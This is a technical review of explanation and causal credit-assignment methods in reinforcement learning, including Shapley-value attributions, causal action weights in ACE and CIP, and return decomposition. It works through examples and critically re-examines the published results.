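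Earlier researchers had mostly applied SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, to an agent's policy or its value function. The 2023 paper argues that neither approach explains how well the agent performs. A variable can affect the choice of action without affecting the return, as the road sign did in the earlier example. The problem with Shapley values for the value function is that they hide variables from the prediction but assume that the agent still sees everything when it acts.

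For example, in a small grid world with four squares, the best action is always North, and the return is 8 from the lower two squares and 9 from the upper two. Without any information, the predicted return is 8.5. In a lower square, knowing the y coordinate reduces the prediction to 8, so y gets a share of −0.5. But hiding y from the agent would not change its return, because it would go north anyway. SVERL's outcome attribution correctly gives y a share of 0.

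In another of their grid worlds, the three attributions differ from one another. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. From state 1 it must move east to state 2, then north three times to reach the goal. Each move gives a reward of -1, the goal gives 10, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. The table applies SVERL's definitions to state 1.

| Known variables | Probability of moving east | Expected return | Predicted value |
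|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/7 | 0 | 7.71 |
| x | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y | 1/3 | 4 | 6.67 |
| x and y | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Share of x** | **+0.76** | **+4** | **−1.19** |
| **Share of y** | **+0.10** | **+2** | **−0.52** |

The share of x is eight times that of y for behaviour, but only twice that of y for the outcome. When the agent knows neither coordinate, it needs seven attempts on average to leave state 1, because it usually walks north into the wall. Knowing y cuts this to three attempts and saves four points, although it raises the probability of moving east only from 1/7 to 1/3. Knowing x as well saves two more points. State 1 is the furthest from the goal, so learning either coordinate lowers the estimate, which makes the prediction shares negative.

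An attribution of the immediate reward would be blank here, since every move from state 1 gives a reward of −1. Calling any of these three maps a "reward heatmap" would therefore be misleading.

Averaging the behaviour or prediction maps of individual states does not give a useful map for the whole task. Beechey and colleagues prove that these shares always average to 0 over the states the agent visits, because they measure deviations from an average. The conditional reward shares in the running example cancel in the same way, but outcome shares need not. Hiding variables in every state instead of just one, as in the 2023 paper, gives an overall picture, with average shares of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y in the second grid world.

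The researchers calculated most of these shares exactly, so the main risk is misinterpreting them. In the 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the shares of x and y in Taxi, a simulation in which a taxi must collect and deliver a passenger. They then argued that y mattered more than x because an agent that didn't know y was more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place and lose 10 points. The 2025 paper corrects the swap, which gives x the larger outcome share in the state they had discussed. Their explanation had seemed plausible because it considered only some of the sets of known variables.

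They recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses and testing them. In Minesweeper, for example, unopened squares with hidden mines had negative outcome shares. One possible reason was that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To test this, the researchers calculated each square's share in the probability of opening that square. The shares were positive, as the hypothesis predicted.

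### Comparing the best action with the others

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SVERL doesn't directly explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their Counterfactual Shapley Values divide the difference between two action values:

`v(K) = Q_K(best action) - Q_K(other action)`

Q_K comes from a separate agent that they train with only the variables in K. They also use a version that averages the difference over all actions. Because Shapley values are linear, a variable's share in the difference is simply its share for the best action minus its share for the other. (*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) has a similar name but divides an outcome among actions at different time steps.)

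The first test by Shi and colleagues is a grid where moving right is always best. For the three squares in the left column, ordinary Shapley values credit the row with 3.2, 4.3 and 5.5 out of a total of about 9, although the row doesn't affect which move is best. One reason is that they assign a value of 0 to the case where no variables are known, so the row can receive credit for the general level of the return, which would be there without it. Comparing actions removes this common level. In the top-left square, the row gets 0 of the advantage of moving right over staying put, and the column gets 2.

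For the bottom-left square, the paper reports an advantage over staying put of −1.2 for the row and 3.2 for the column, and explains the difference by the different squares that the moves lead to. The paper again seems to be explaining an error. The same table lists shares of 5.5 and 5.5 for the square to the right, but the calculation uses 4.3 and 6.8, which belong to the square above it. With the correct numbers, the advantage is again 0 for the row and 2 for the column.

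The Taxi results have a more serious problem. By the efficiency axiom, the shares must add up to the best action's average advantage over all actions, which cannot be negative. In the two states that Shi and colleagues analyse, the shares add up to about −1.5 and −1.1. So either some of these numbers are wrong, or the action labelled best was not the best according to the trained agent.

Shi and colleagues judged the attributions only by whether they made sense. Those for the first Taxi state did, because the taxi should drop off its passenger there and only the destination had a positive share. Adding up the four shares would have been a better check.

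Beechey and colleagues also object more generally to training a new agent for each set of variables. An agent that learns without a variable may develop a different strategy, so its action values don't show how the original agent would have acted without that variable. Training may also fail if the remaining variables contain too little information.

### Using the shares during training

Shapley values usually describe an agent that has finished learning. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use them to guide the learning itself. Their method, RSA2C, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of states. The actor stores example states and chooses an action according to how similar the current state is to each of them:

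`similarity = exp(-0.5 * sum over i of w_i * (s_i - stored s_i)^2)`

The weight w_i is the Shapley share of variable i in the critic's value estimate. A larger weight makes the actor more sensitive to differences in that variable.

The formula raises any weight below a small positive minimum to that minimum. Li and colleagues assume that the shares are not negative, but Shapley values are often negative. With negative shares, the formula would treat a variable that greatly lowers the value estimate as almost irrelevant.

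RSA2C has a marginal and a conditional version. The paper's abstract swaps their usual labels, but its equations show which is which. The table shows average returns over ten runs. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) is a standard algorithm that uses neural networks.

| Task | RSA2C, marginal | RSA2C, conditional | Without Shapley weights | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −140 | −142 | −719 | −161 |
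| BipedalWalker | 279 | 276 | 264 | 314 |
| Ant | 962 | 971 | 954 | 3,764 |

The weights made a large difference in Pendulum, where the agent must swing a rod upright and observes only three state variables. When all variables had the same weight, the return was −693. In Ant, which has 105 state variables in the version Li and colleagues used, the gain was very small, and an older kernel method without Shapley values reached 965. They suggest that their kernel functions are too limited for such a complex task.

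Li and colleagues' only direct check of the attributions was to look at plots. Pendulum's state variables are the cosine and sine of the rod's angle and its angular speed. At the end of training, the marginal version gave the largest share to the cosine, followed by the sine and then the speed. The conditional version spread the shares more evenly. Li and colleagues offer a physical reason for each pattern, and the two versions' returns are nearly equal, so neither the explanations nor the returns show which attribution is better.

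The marginal version can combine a cosine of 1 with a sine of 1, although no angle has both. A more direct test would have been to assign the same weights to the wrong variables. If the agent still learned well, the gain could not have come from identifying the important variables.

Even correct shares would describe the critic's predictions, not the reward function or the agent's performance. Li and colleagues motivate the method with the effect of state variables on the reward, but a variable can have a large share of the value estimate simply because it indicates how far the agent is from its goal.

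### Computing and approximating the shares

An exact Shapley value requires v(K) for every set of variables, and each additional variable doubles the number of sets. The 4 state variables in Taxi form 16 sets. The 16 squares in the Minesweeper game form 65,536 sets. Beechey and colleagues describe this game as close to the limit of exact calculation, and they still had to estimate its expected returns by playing out many games. The 119 state and action variables in Ant form about 7·10³⁵ sets.

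For the marginal attribution of a reward, a correct causal mask reduces the work because every variable outside the mask gets 0. However, Ant's 27 used state variables and 8 action variables would still form 34 billion sets. Splitting the reward into its named terms reduces the work more. For example, each squared torque in Ant's control cost depends on a single action variable, so that variable's share of the cost is the term's current value minus its average. Neither shortcut works in general for conditional attribution, because a variable outside the mask or the term can still carry information about the variables inside.

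We usually approximate Shapley values by sampling. We draw a random order of the variables, find those that come before variable i, and estimate how much adding i to them changes the result. The average over many draws approaches the exact share. Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws, so in a map with many variables, small shares can be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

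Conditional shares also require states that match the known variables. With continuous variables, recorded data rarely contain an exact match, so a model must learn which states are likely. Outcome shares are even harder to compute because each v(K) is the expected return of a different policy. Beechey and colleagues outline a sampling method for all three kinds of attribution in SVERL but don't test it.

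RSA2C uses kernel functions to calculate each v(K) directly instead of averaging over sampled states. This reduces the computation for each set but not the number of sets. In Ant, a training round took 25% longer with the conditional version than with the marginal version.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, a faster version of SVERL. It approximates the shares for tasks with many steps, can learn from data that a different policy collected, and updates the explanations as the agent's behaviour changes.

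## Causal weights that change while the agent learns

ACE, the method of Ji and colleagues, updates its attributions during training, as FastSVERL does. It regularly re-estimates the causal weight of each action variable from recent data, and the agent then experiments more with the variables that have large weights.

These weights rise and fall as the agent learns, although the reward function stays the same. The meaning of these changes depends on how ACE computes the weights.

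### More exploration where the weight is larger

ACE builds on SAC, which adds a bonus for entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and SAC treats all action variables alike. ACE multiplies the entropy of each action variable by that variable's causal weight:

`weighted entropy = w1*H1 + w2*H2 + ...`

`H_i = -(average of log π(a_i | s))`

Here w_i is the causal weight of action variable i, and π(a_i | s) is the probability density that the policy gives to the value a_i in state s. At each step, the agent earns the reward plus α times the weighted entropy, where α sets the strength of the bonus. If every weight is 1 and the policy draws the action variables independently, this reduces to the ordinary SAC objective.

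A larger weight w makes the agent vary an action variable more widely. Suppose the policy draws the variable from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so its entropy is ln σ plus a constant, and that deviating from the best value lowers the reward by k·σ²/2 on average. The best trade-off between entropy and reward is then σ² = α·w/k, so quadrupling the weight doubles σ.

The bonus only works for positive weights. A weight of 0 removes the incentive to experiment, and a negative weight turns the bonus into a penalty. To explore the influential variables, the agent would need the absolute value of each weight. Ji and colleagues define the weights as signed effects and don't explain what they do with negative ones.

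ACE recomputes the weights every 10,000 steps from the latest 10,000 transitions, each of which records one step's state, action, reward and next state. Consecutive estimates therefore share no data, unlike GRD's snapshots. A run of a million steps gives 100 estimates for each variable.

### What DirectLiNGAM assumes

ACE gets its weights from a causal discovery algorithm that *DirectLiNGAM* (2011) introduced. The algorithm assumes that:

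- every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, so all effects are linear;
- the causal graph has no cycles;
- the noise terms are independent of one another and not normally distributed;
- no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones.

The algorithm doesn't need the faithfulness assumption. Given enough data that strictly follow this model, it finds the right graph and weights.

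It works in two stages. The first puts the variables in a causal order, using the fact that predicting a cause from its effect can leave errors that depend on the effect. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is x plus independent noise with the same distribution. If we predict y from x, the errors are the noise, which is independent of x. If we predict x from y, the size of the errors depends on y. When y is 2, x must be 1, but when y is 0, x could be anything from −1 to 1. With normal distributions, the errors would be independent of the predictor in both directions, so they wouldn't reveal which variable is the cause.

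The second stage estimates the size of each effect by predicting each variable from those before it in the order, for example with least squares. If the first stage wrongly places the reward before an action variable, the action variable gets a weight of 0, however large its real effect. Using the time order could prevent this mistake, because an action always precedes its reward.

The running example, `r = 3*s1 + a1 - a2^2 + noise`, violates two of the assumptions. Its sensors follow normal distributions, so the algorithm couldn't determine whether s1 influences s2 or the reverse. More importantly for the action weights, the effect of a2 is not linear. The same problem arises in Ant, one of the tasks on which Ji and colleagues test ACE, because its control cost is also squared. Their theorem guarantees that the arrows into the reward are identifiable, but identifying the sizes of the effects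 requires linear effects and non-normal noise. In Ant, the theory therefore covers whether a torque affects the reward, but not the weight that ACE gives it.

*Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with cases where the assumption about hidden variables fails. It too adds a "causal entropy" to the reward, but here the term means the entropy of the agent's actions when an intervention sets the state. This equals ordinary entropy if there are no confounders, and it doesn't weight individual action variables.

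### The weight curves of the hammer task

In one of ACE's test tasks, a robot arm must hammer a screw into a wall. Its four action variables control movement left or right (x), forward or back (y), and up or down (z), and the torque of the grip. Ji and colleagues plot the four variables' causal weights during training and describe three stages. At first, the z and grip weights are high while the robot learns to lower its arm and hold the hammer. Then the x and y weights rise and the grip weight falls as the robot improves its path to the screw. Finally, the z and grip weights rise again as the robot learns to strike steadily and quickly.

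They describe three other tasks with the same robot in a similar way:

| Task | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Height and grip up | x and y up, grip down | Grip and height up |
| Placing an object behind a wall | Height and grip up | x, y and height up, grip down | Grip and height up |
| Basketball | Grip up | x and y up, grip down | Height up, y down |
| Pushing with a stick | Height and grip up | y and grip up, x down | x up, y down |

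These stages follow the order of events within one successful attempt, but the curves cover the whole of training. Late in training, a successful robot reaches, grasps, carries and strikes in every episode. The explanations are plausible, but each weight is computed from 10,000 transitions that mix these phases, so the curves don't separate them.

For a simulated hand with 29 action variables, Ji and colleagues instead explain differences in weight between joints. When the hand opens a door, the middle finger joints have the largest weights of the finger joints, and Ji and colleagues link this to turning the handle. When it spins a pen, the end joints of three fingers matter most, which they link to finer movements. They have no correct weights for comparison, so the only check is whether the explanations sound right.

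### Why a weight moves when the reward function does not

In the running example, the linear weight of a2 is −2m, where m is the agent's mean effort. This follows because a2 is normal with variance 1 and independent of the other variables. Its least-squares weight is its covariance with the reward divided by its own variance:

`weight of a2 = Cov(a2, -a2^2) / Var(a2)`

`Cov(a2, a2^2) = E[a2^3] - E[a2]*E[a2^2] = (m^3 + 3m) - m*(m^2 + 1) = 2m`

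Now suppose that a larger a2 also moves the robot into states with higher rewards, so the agent gradually learns to use more effort:

| Stage of training | Mean effort m | Weight of a1 | Weight of a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Late | 1.5 | 1 | −3 |

Early in training, a2 seems irrelevant. Halfway through, it has as large an effect as a1, and by the end its effect is three times as large. The reward formula is the same in all three rows. A straight line fitted to a curve has the slope of the part of the curve where the data lie, and the agent has moved to a steeper part. The curve of weights therefore reflects both the reward function and the data the current policy produces.

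In a task like hammering, the agent's behaviour also changes how often a variable affects the reward. Suppose a reward term equals the grip variable while the robot holds the hammer, and 0 otherwise. If the grip varies around 0 in the same way at all times, its weight is the share of steps on which the robot holds the hammer. An agent that learns to hold the hammer on 60% of steps instead of 5% raises the weight from 0.05 to 0.6.

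A linear model can even give a nonzero weight to an action that has no effect on the reward. Suppose the reward is −s², a penalty for distance from a target, and the agent pushes harder when it is further away, so that a = s² plus a random part. If s is standard normal and the random part has variance 1, the action gets a weight of −0.67, because it is correlated with s² and the linear model has no s² term. If the agent becomes more consistent and the variance falls to 0.1, the weight moves to −0.95.

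Finally, the estimates become less precise as a policy becomes less random. Suppose a trained agent chooses a1 as a weighted sum of the state variables, plus a random part with standard deviation 0.01. With 10,000 transitions and a residual standard deviation of 1 in the reward, the standard error of a1's weight is 1/(0.01·100) = 1, which is as large as the weight itself. Some late changes in such a curve may therefore be due to chance.

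### Shifting priorities or shifting data

Ji and colleagues interpret the curves differently, taking a large weight to mean that the variable is the one the agent most needs to practise at that stage. They write on the project page that the weights in the hammer task reflect "changing priorities", and in the paper that agents "purposefully focus on various primitive behaviors" during training.

A causal weight estimates how the reward at the current step responds to a variable in recent data, not how much the agent could still improve by practising. A robot that has mastered its grip can still have a large grip weight, because loosening the grip would reduce its reward. A robot that has never lifted the hammer has no data on the rewards that come from lifting it, so its grip weight may be small when practice would help most. Because the weights concern only immediate rewards, they also leave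 out the benefit of actions that are rewarded only several steps later.

In the task with the wall, the paper interprets the early weight on height and grip in two ways. A caption presents it as the right thing to learn first, while an appendix describes it as a bias that the wall causes and that the agent has to overcome.

Both accounts could be partly right. When the robot starts to hold the hammer more often, its grip affects the reward on more steps. But they make different predictions, which researchers could test by computing the weights for an ordinary SAC agent without using them in its training. If the weights show priorities, the grip weight should be high while the robot is bad at gripping and fall once it has learned. If they follow the data, the grip weight should rise after the robot begins to hold the hammer and stay high as long as it keeps doing so.

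Another test would train one group of agents with weights that ACE updates as usual, a second with fixed weights averaged over an earlier run, and a third with the weights from that run in the wrong order. If each stage of learning has its own priorities, the first group should learn fastest. If the fixed weights work equally well, the rises and falls don't matter for learning, whatever causes them.

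*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar drift without suggesting that the task changed. Its agent learns how much weight to give an exploration bonus, based on how well the bonus correlates with later rewards. The weight declined during training, which the paper attributes to the improving policy, since exploration adds less once the agent obtains rewards reliably. When rewards were extremely rare, the correlation was close to zero and the weight hardly adapted.

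### What the weights contributed to ACE's results

Ji and colleagues tested ACE on 29 tasks, with six runs for each. They report the following improvements over earlier methods such as SAC:

| Type of task | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Manipulation with a robot arm | 2.1 times |
| Locomotion | 1.1 times |
| Manipulation with a robot hand | 2.2 times |
| Sparse rewards | 3.7 times |

ACE reached a 100% success rate on three very hard arm tasks, including the one with the wall, where the other methods often struggled. On average, training took 0.69 hours longer than with SAC.

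Part of this improvement comes from the way ACE resets its networks, rather than from the weights. Every 200,000 steps, it measures the share of neurons whose gradients are very small compared with the average in their layer, which suggests they have almost stopped learning. It then blends the network's parameters with random ones, adding more randomness when this share is larger.

In ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time, both parts helped. In an earlier version of the paper, Ji and colleagues wrote that the weighted entropy brought the largest improvement over SAC. Resets alone also improved SAC. On three hard arm tasks, the version without resets fell short of the expected performance and many of its neurons stayed inactive, so success on the hardest tasks depends on the resets. In some locomotion tasks, the version without resets did at least as well as the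 full method.

The best evidence for the weights is the comparison between ACE and SAC with resets, since only ACE weights the action variables. It shows that unequal weights can be better than equal ones, but not that the weights have to change during training, because none of the ablations used frozen or shuffled weights.

Ji and colleagues added ACE to CQL, an algorithm that learns from a fixed data set, and the average score rose on all four tasks, for example from 47.0 to 50.2 on HalfCheetah. Weights estimated from an entire fixed data set can't change over time, so the gain might not depend on changing weights. However, the resets may also have contributed, and on two of the tasks the gain was smaller than the standard deviation.

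They also replaced DirectLiNGAM with another discovery algorithm, DAGMA, in two tasks, including the hammer task, and the success rates were similar. The paper doesn't compare the two sets of weights, so we don't know whether the algorithms produced similar weights or different weights that worked about equally well.

The large gain with sparse rewards is the hardest result to explain by the weights. Ji and colleagues attribute it mainly to the weighted entropy, which they think detects the hidden relation between actions and reward. But if the reward is the same at every step until the agent first succeeds, the early data contain no such relation, so the weights can't direct the agent to its first success, though they can help it repeat one.

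### Extending the weights to state variables

ACE estimates weights for actions only. CIP, a method by Cao and colleagues, also weights the state variables. It runs DirectLiNGAM once to find the effects of the state on the reward, and again to find the effects of the actions.

When a state variable's weight falls below the threshold, CIP swaps its values between recorded transitions. In the running example, suppose one transition has s1 = 2 and s2 = 1.8, and another has s1 = −1 and s2 = −1.2. Since s2 doesn't affect the reward, CIP can create a new transition with s1 = 2 and s2 = −1.2 and keep the first transition's reward. An agent that trains on many such transitions learns not to rely on s2, without collecting more experience.

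Cao and colleagues call the irrelevant variables "uncontrollable", although the test only concerns their effect on the reward. The position of the goal matters a great deal to a football player who can't control it, while an idle hand usually doesn't matter even though the player can control it. Selvakumar uses the label "controlled" in its ordinary sense.

Swapping is safe only if a variable really is irrelevant, and a low weight doesn't guarantee this:

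- **Indirect effects.** Battery charge may affect the reward only through motor speed and forward speed. If CIP swaps the battery charge, it can create a robot with an empty battery whose motor keeps running, and the agent learns that charging is unnecessary.
- **Curved effects.** If the reward is highest at the centre of a track and the robot strays equally to both sides, the linear weight of its position is 0. CIP would then swap the position but keep the old reward, which is now wrong.
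- **Negative effects.** The published formula compares the signed weight with the threshold. Taken literally, it classifies a variable that strongly lowers the reward as irrelevant.

CIP uses the action weights in two ways. It multiplies each action variable by its weight, and it adds a bonus for empowerment, which measures how much influence the agent has over what happens next:

`empowerment = H(action | state) - H(action | state, next state)`

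The first term is large when the agent varies its actions. The second is small when we can work out from the next state which action the agent took. Together they favour varied actions with recognisable consequences. In both terms, CIP weights the entropy of each action variable as ACE does.

Cao and colleagues tested CIP on 39 tasks with four runs each. The table shows average returns and standard deviations for three locomotion tasks. BAC is an algorithm that makes more use of the agent's past successes.

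| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP | 12,594 ± 210 | 6,418 ± 81 | 5,624 ± 91 |
| CIP without swapping | 12,225 ± 102 | 6,231 ± 81 | 5,294 ± 41 |
| CIP without empowerment | 10,986 ± 572 | 6,295 ± 210 | 5,547 ± 91 |
| ACE | 9,390 ± 25 | 5,922 ± 106 | 4,922 ± 96 |
| BAC | 10,276 ± 34 | 6,511 ± 30 | 3,316 ± 702 |
| SAC | 10,888 ± 240 | 6,062 ± 105 | 5,251 ± 106 |

CIP had the highest return in six of eight locomotion tasks, and BAC was ahead in Ant and one other task. On HalfCheetah, most of CIP's advantage over SAC disappears without the empowerment bonus. Cao and colleagues didn't test empowerment with equal weights, so this result doesn't show that the causal weights are responsible for the advantage.

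ACE's results are more surprising. It did worse than plain SAC in all three of these tasks and in five of the eight overall, whereas Ji and colleagues had reported improvements in every locomotion task, especially in HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Ji and colleagues also found ACE clearly better than SAC in a task where a robot hand opens a door, but neither made much progress in Cao and colleagues' test. Different settings may explain part of these disagreements. For example, Cao and colleagues used training batches of 256 transitions in several of these tasks, while Ji and colleagues always used 512. Even so, ACE's small advantage in locomotion doesn't seem to be robust.

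Cao and colleagues chose DirectLiNGAM after comparing it with two other discovery algorithms, GES and PC, on three tasks. The agents learned best with DirectLiNGAM, and the other two often ran out of memory. Comparing how well agents learn is a sensible way to choose part of a learning algorithm, but it doesn't show which graph was most accurate. Swapping variables could help simply by adding variety to the training data. A comparison with swaps of randomly chosen variables would show how much the graph contributes.

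The paper also describes the noise in the reward as normally distributed, which conflicts with DirectLiNGAM's requirement that noise not be normal. This probably matters little for arrows into the reward, because their direction is known in advance. A more serious limitation, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge, is that CIP doesn't adequately handle data whose distribution changes. A learning agent produces such data, so a variable's weight can cross the threshold just because the policy has changed.

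### One weight for each member of a team

*Causality-Aware Efficient Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams that share one reward. Its method, CEE, gives each agent a single weight instead of weighting each action variable. Agents with larger weights get a larger entropy bonus. CEE also hides the lowest-weighted state variables from the network that combines the agents' value estimates.

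CEE estimates the agents' weights from their actions and the team's reward, and leaves out the state. This makes the state a confounder even if every effect is linear. In football, for example, a defender may move forward whenever the ball is near the opposing goal. Goals are more likely at those moments anyway, so the defender can get credit for them. The paper describes DirectLiNGAM as accounting for possible confounding, but DirectLiNGAM can only account for variables in the data.

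The meaning of a weight is also less clear than in ACE. A player chooses among options such as passing, moving and shooting, which have no natural order. A linear weight depends on which number stands for each option, and the paper doesn't explain how it assigns the numbers.

In 12 battle scenarios based on the game StarCraft II, CEE won 55.9% of games on average over five runs. Soft-QMIX, the most similar method without causal weights, won 50.9%. CEE had the highest average in every scenario, but some margins were much smaller than the standard deviations. In one such scenario, CEE won 80.1% of games and the next best method won 79.4%.

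The paper includes a heatmap of the weights for one scenario, with the five agents as rows and training steps as columns. Agents 0 and 1 have the highest weights throughout. Agent 4 has the lowest, which according to the paper reflects a smaller influence on the team's performance. But the colour scale runs only from about 1.00 to 1.10, so even a strong contrast in colour represents a difference of at most about 10% in the entropy bonus.

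Another experiment suggests that this difference has little effect on the results. The researchers varied α, the strength of the whole bonus, in three scenarios where CEE won 78% to 80% of games. With α at 0.00000001, the bonus and the agent weights inside it barely affect training. CEE still won more than 70% of games in each scenario, compared with 63% to 69% for QMIX, an older method without the entropy bonus. Much of CEE's advantage over QMIX must therefore come from something other than the weights in the heatmap.

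## How weights are spread over the steps of an episode

The causal weights in ACE and CIP leave out the rewards that an action brings through later states. An action's effect on the return can be much larger than its effect on the immediate reward, or have the opposite sign.

### Effects now and effects through later states

Suppose an episode of the running example has two steps. The reward at each step is still `r = 3*s1 + a1 - a2^2 + noise`, and the only link between the steps is that raising a1 by 1 at step one raises s1 by 0.5 at step two. This adds 3·0.5 = 1.5 to the second reward, on top of the 1 that a1 adds to the first. Without discounting, a1 has these effects:

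| a1 raised by 1 at | First reward | Second reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step one | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Step two | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At both steps, a causal mask would have the entry 1 for a1, and ACE would give it a weight of 1.

Unlike the direct effects, the effect on the return depends on what the agent does later. Suppose that at step two the agent sets a1 to −2 times s1 plus a random part. The rise of 0.5 in s1 then lowers a1 by 1, and the effect of the first action on the return drops from 2.5 to 1.5. Even s2 affects the return if the agent uses it to choose a1.

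*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) also follows effects through time, but it explains the agent's actions instead of its rewards. In its example of crop irrigation, today's humidity affects today's watering both directly and through the weight of the crop, and it can affect tomorrow's watering too. The method shifts one state variable slightly in a learned causal model, keeps the noise the same, and divides the change in the action by the size of the shift. The user has to supply the arrows of the causal graph. A variable that affects the reward can still get an importance of 0. Pests, for example, reduce the harvest but don't change how much water the crop needs. A second version uses the change in the expected return instead. It would give the pests some importance, but it no longer shows what the watering decision depends on.

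### From one number per step to a grid of steps

*RUDDER* trains a neural network with a memory to predict the final return after every step, and credits each step with the change in the prediction. The credits sum to the last prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel. A correction at the end makes up any difference between the last prediction and the real return. In the Atari game Bowling, where the agent received its reward only at the end of the episode, the method moved the reward to the moments when the agent steered the ball into the pins.

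The network could make good predictions without finding such moments. If the last screen shows the final score, for example, the network can predict the return from that screen alone, and the last step gets all the credit. The researchers call this problem "explaining away" and reduce it by giving the network the differences between successive states, so that no single input contains the whole history. They also warn that prediction errors can create spurious rewards at steps where nothing important happened.

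Even perfect predictions don't separate the agent's contribution from luck. Suppose the agent in the two-step example observes s1 = 1 and chooses a1 = 1 and a2 = 0. We would expect s1 to be 0.5 at step two, but by chance it is 2.5. The agent then chooses a1 = 0 and a2 = 1. Without reward noise, the rewards are 4 and 6.5. RUDDER would credit step one with 4.5 and step two with 6. The agent's second action was no better than its average action, so the whole 6 comes from the lucky value of s1.

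A single row of credits also doesn't show which reward an action led to, which requires a grid with actions as rows and rewards as columns. In *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*, Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues (2021) learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair of an earlier state and a later reward. The agent judges an action by the weighted sum of the rewards that follow it. To improve the weights, the method updates the policy, collects a new episode with the updated policy, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the update more successful.

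In Zheng and colleagues' Key-to-Door task, the agent can pick up a key during the first 15 steps. It then collects apples for 90 steps, and in the last 15 steps it earns a reward of 10 if it opens a door, which requires the key. In the heatmap they drew by hand, the rows for the key phase have blank cells for apple rewards and filled cells for door rewards, because the key affects only the door. The learned heatmap looks much the same, even though the apples give noisy rewards that make the value of the key hard to detect.

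The hand-drawn map reflects more than causes, however. Within the apple phase, its weights shrink by about 8% with each step of delay because this helps the agent learn quickly. In a smaller task with 45 states, the hand-drawn weights were 1 wherever a reward depended on the action and 0 elsewhere. The learned weights moved in the same direction, and agents learned even faster with them than with the hand-drawn weights.

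A high weight means that a reward is worth considering when judging an action, but it doesn't give the size or sign of the action's effect. For a1 at step one of the running example, the hand-drawn grid would contain 1 for both rewards, although the effects are 1 and 1.5. The entries would still be 1 if a1 lowered both rewards.

### Shifting the actions of a trained agent

A direct way to measure an action's effect on the return is to change the action and see how the return changes. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do this with trained agents in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They add a small random number to the agent's chosen actions, let the episode continue, and record the return. They make the typical size of these shifts as large as it can be without noticeably harming performance, so the agent still behaves much as usual.

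An episode with three variables and 200 steps contains 600 numbers. The method, nonlinear Targeted Causal Reduction (nTCR), condenses them into one high-level cause, Z, by learning two maps. The trajectory map turns the states and actions of an episode into a value of Z. The shift map turns the shifts into a change in Z. A simple model then connects Z to the return:

`return = α*Z + constant + noise`

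In this model, shifts can change the return only by changing Z. The method has to find a Z for which this simplified account agrees with what happens in the simulator. Kekić and colleagues call this interventional consistency. There are two ways to work out the effect of a shift, and they should give the same result:

1. Run the simulator with the shift, and compute Z and the return from the recorded episodes.
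2. Start from the usual distribution of Z, change it by the amount the shift map gives, and use the simple model to predict the return.

The consistency loss measures the average disagreement:

`L_consistency = average over shifts of D(recorded Z and return, predicted Z and return)`

D compares means, variances and the covariance of Z and the return. For a single quantity with recorded mean m and standard deviation s, and predicted mean m' and standard deviation s', it would be

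`D = ln(s'/s) + (s^2 + (m - m')^2)/(2*s'^2) - 1/2`

This is 0 when the means match and the standard deviations match. The researchers estimate them by running many episodes with the same shifts but different random starts.

If we shift only a1 in the two-step example and set α to 1, the correct shift map is 2.5 times the shift at step one plus 1 times the shift at step two. The weights 2.5 and 1 are the effects on the return from the table above.

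Distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different shapes, so a flexible trajectory map can produce a Z with several separate peaks, which is hard to interpret. The normality term discourages this. It rescales Z to mean 0 and variance 1, then measures the area between its cumulative distribution curve and that of a standard normal distribution. In tests on invented causal models, the term helped most when the shifts were weak compared with the natural noise, and made little difference when they were stronger.

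### When only one explanation fits

Kekić and colleagues prove that if an exactly consistent trajectory map exists, it is the only one, apart from a change of scale and an added constant. The proof requires that:

- each variable equals a function of its causes plus noise, and the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards;
- the noise in the states and actions has a density whose Fourier transform is never zero, as is the case for normal noise;
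- Z has a nonzero effect on the return;
- consistency holds for every possible shift of every state and action variable.

The proof uses the fact that two valid maps must have the same average under every shift. Their difference therefore averages to 0 over the noise, however the noise is shifted. With noise of this kind, that is possible only if the difference is 0 everywhere.

The experiments with agents don't meet the last condition, because the researchers shift actions but not states. The running example shows why this matters. If we ignore a2, both of these trajectory maps are exactly consistent with every shift of a1:

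| Map | s1, step one | a1, step one | s1, step two | a1, step two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Effects of actions on the return | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the first map, a shift of 1 at step one adds 1 to Z through a1 and 1.5 through s1 at step two. In the second, it adds 2.5 through a1 alone. The shift map is the same in both cases, but the first heatmap shows s1 as the most important variable and the second leaves it blank. Shifting s1 would distinguish the two, because the return would change by 3 for each unit while Z in the second map would not change.

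The shift map is therefore the more reliable guide to how an action affects the return. The trajectory map shows one way to tell good episodes from bad ones, and there may be others.

The guarantee also doesn't establish that an exact solution exists, although the researchers construct a family of models that have one. A further limit is their conjecture that infinitely many maps would fit if the shifts left part of the range untried. They tested the method on ten random causal models from the family with exact solutions, each with nine causes and one target, and shifted all nine causes. They used ten million different shifts per model, with 1,024 samples for each. The consistency loss fell almost to 0, and the learned maps approached the known solutions.

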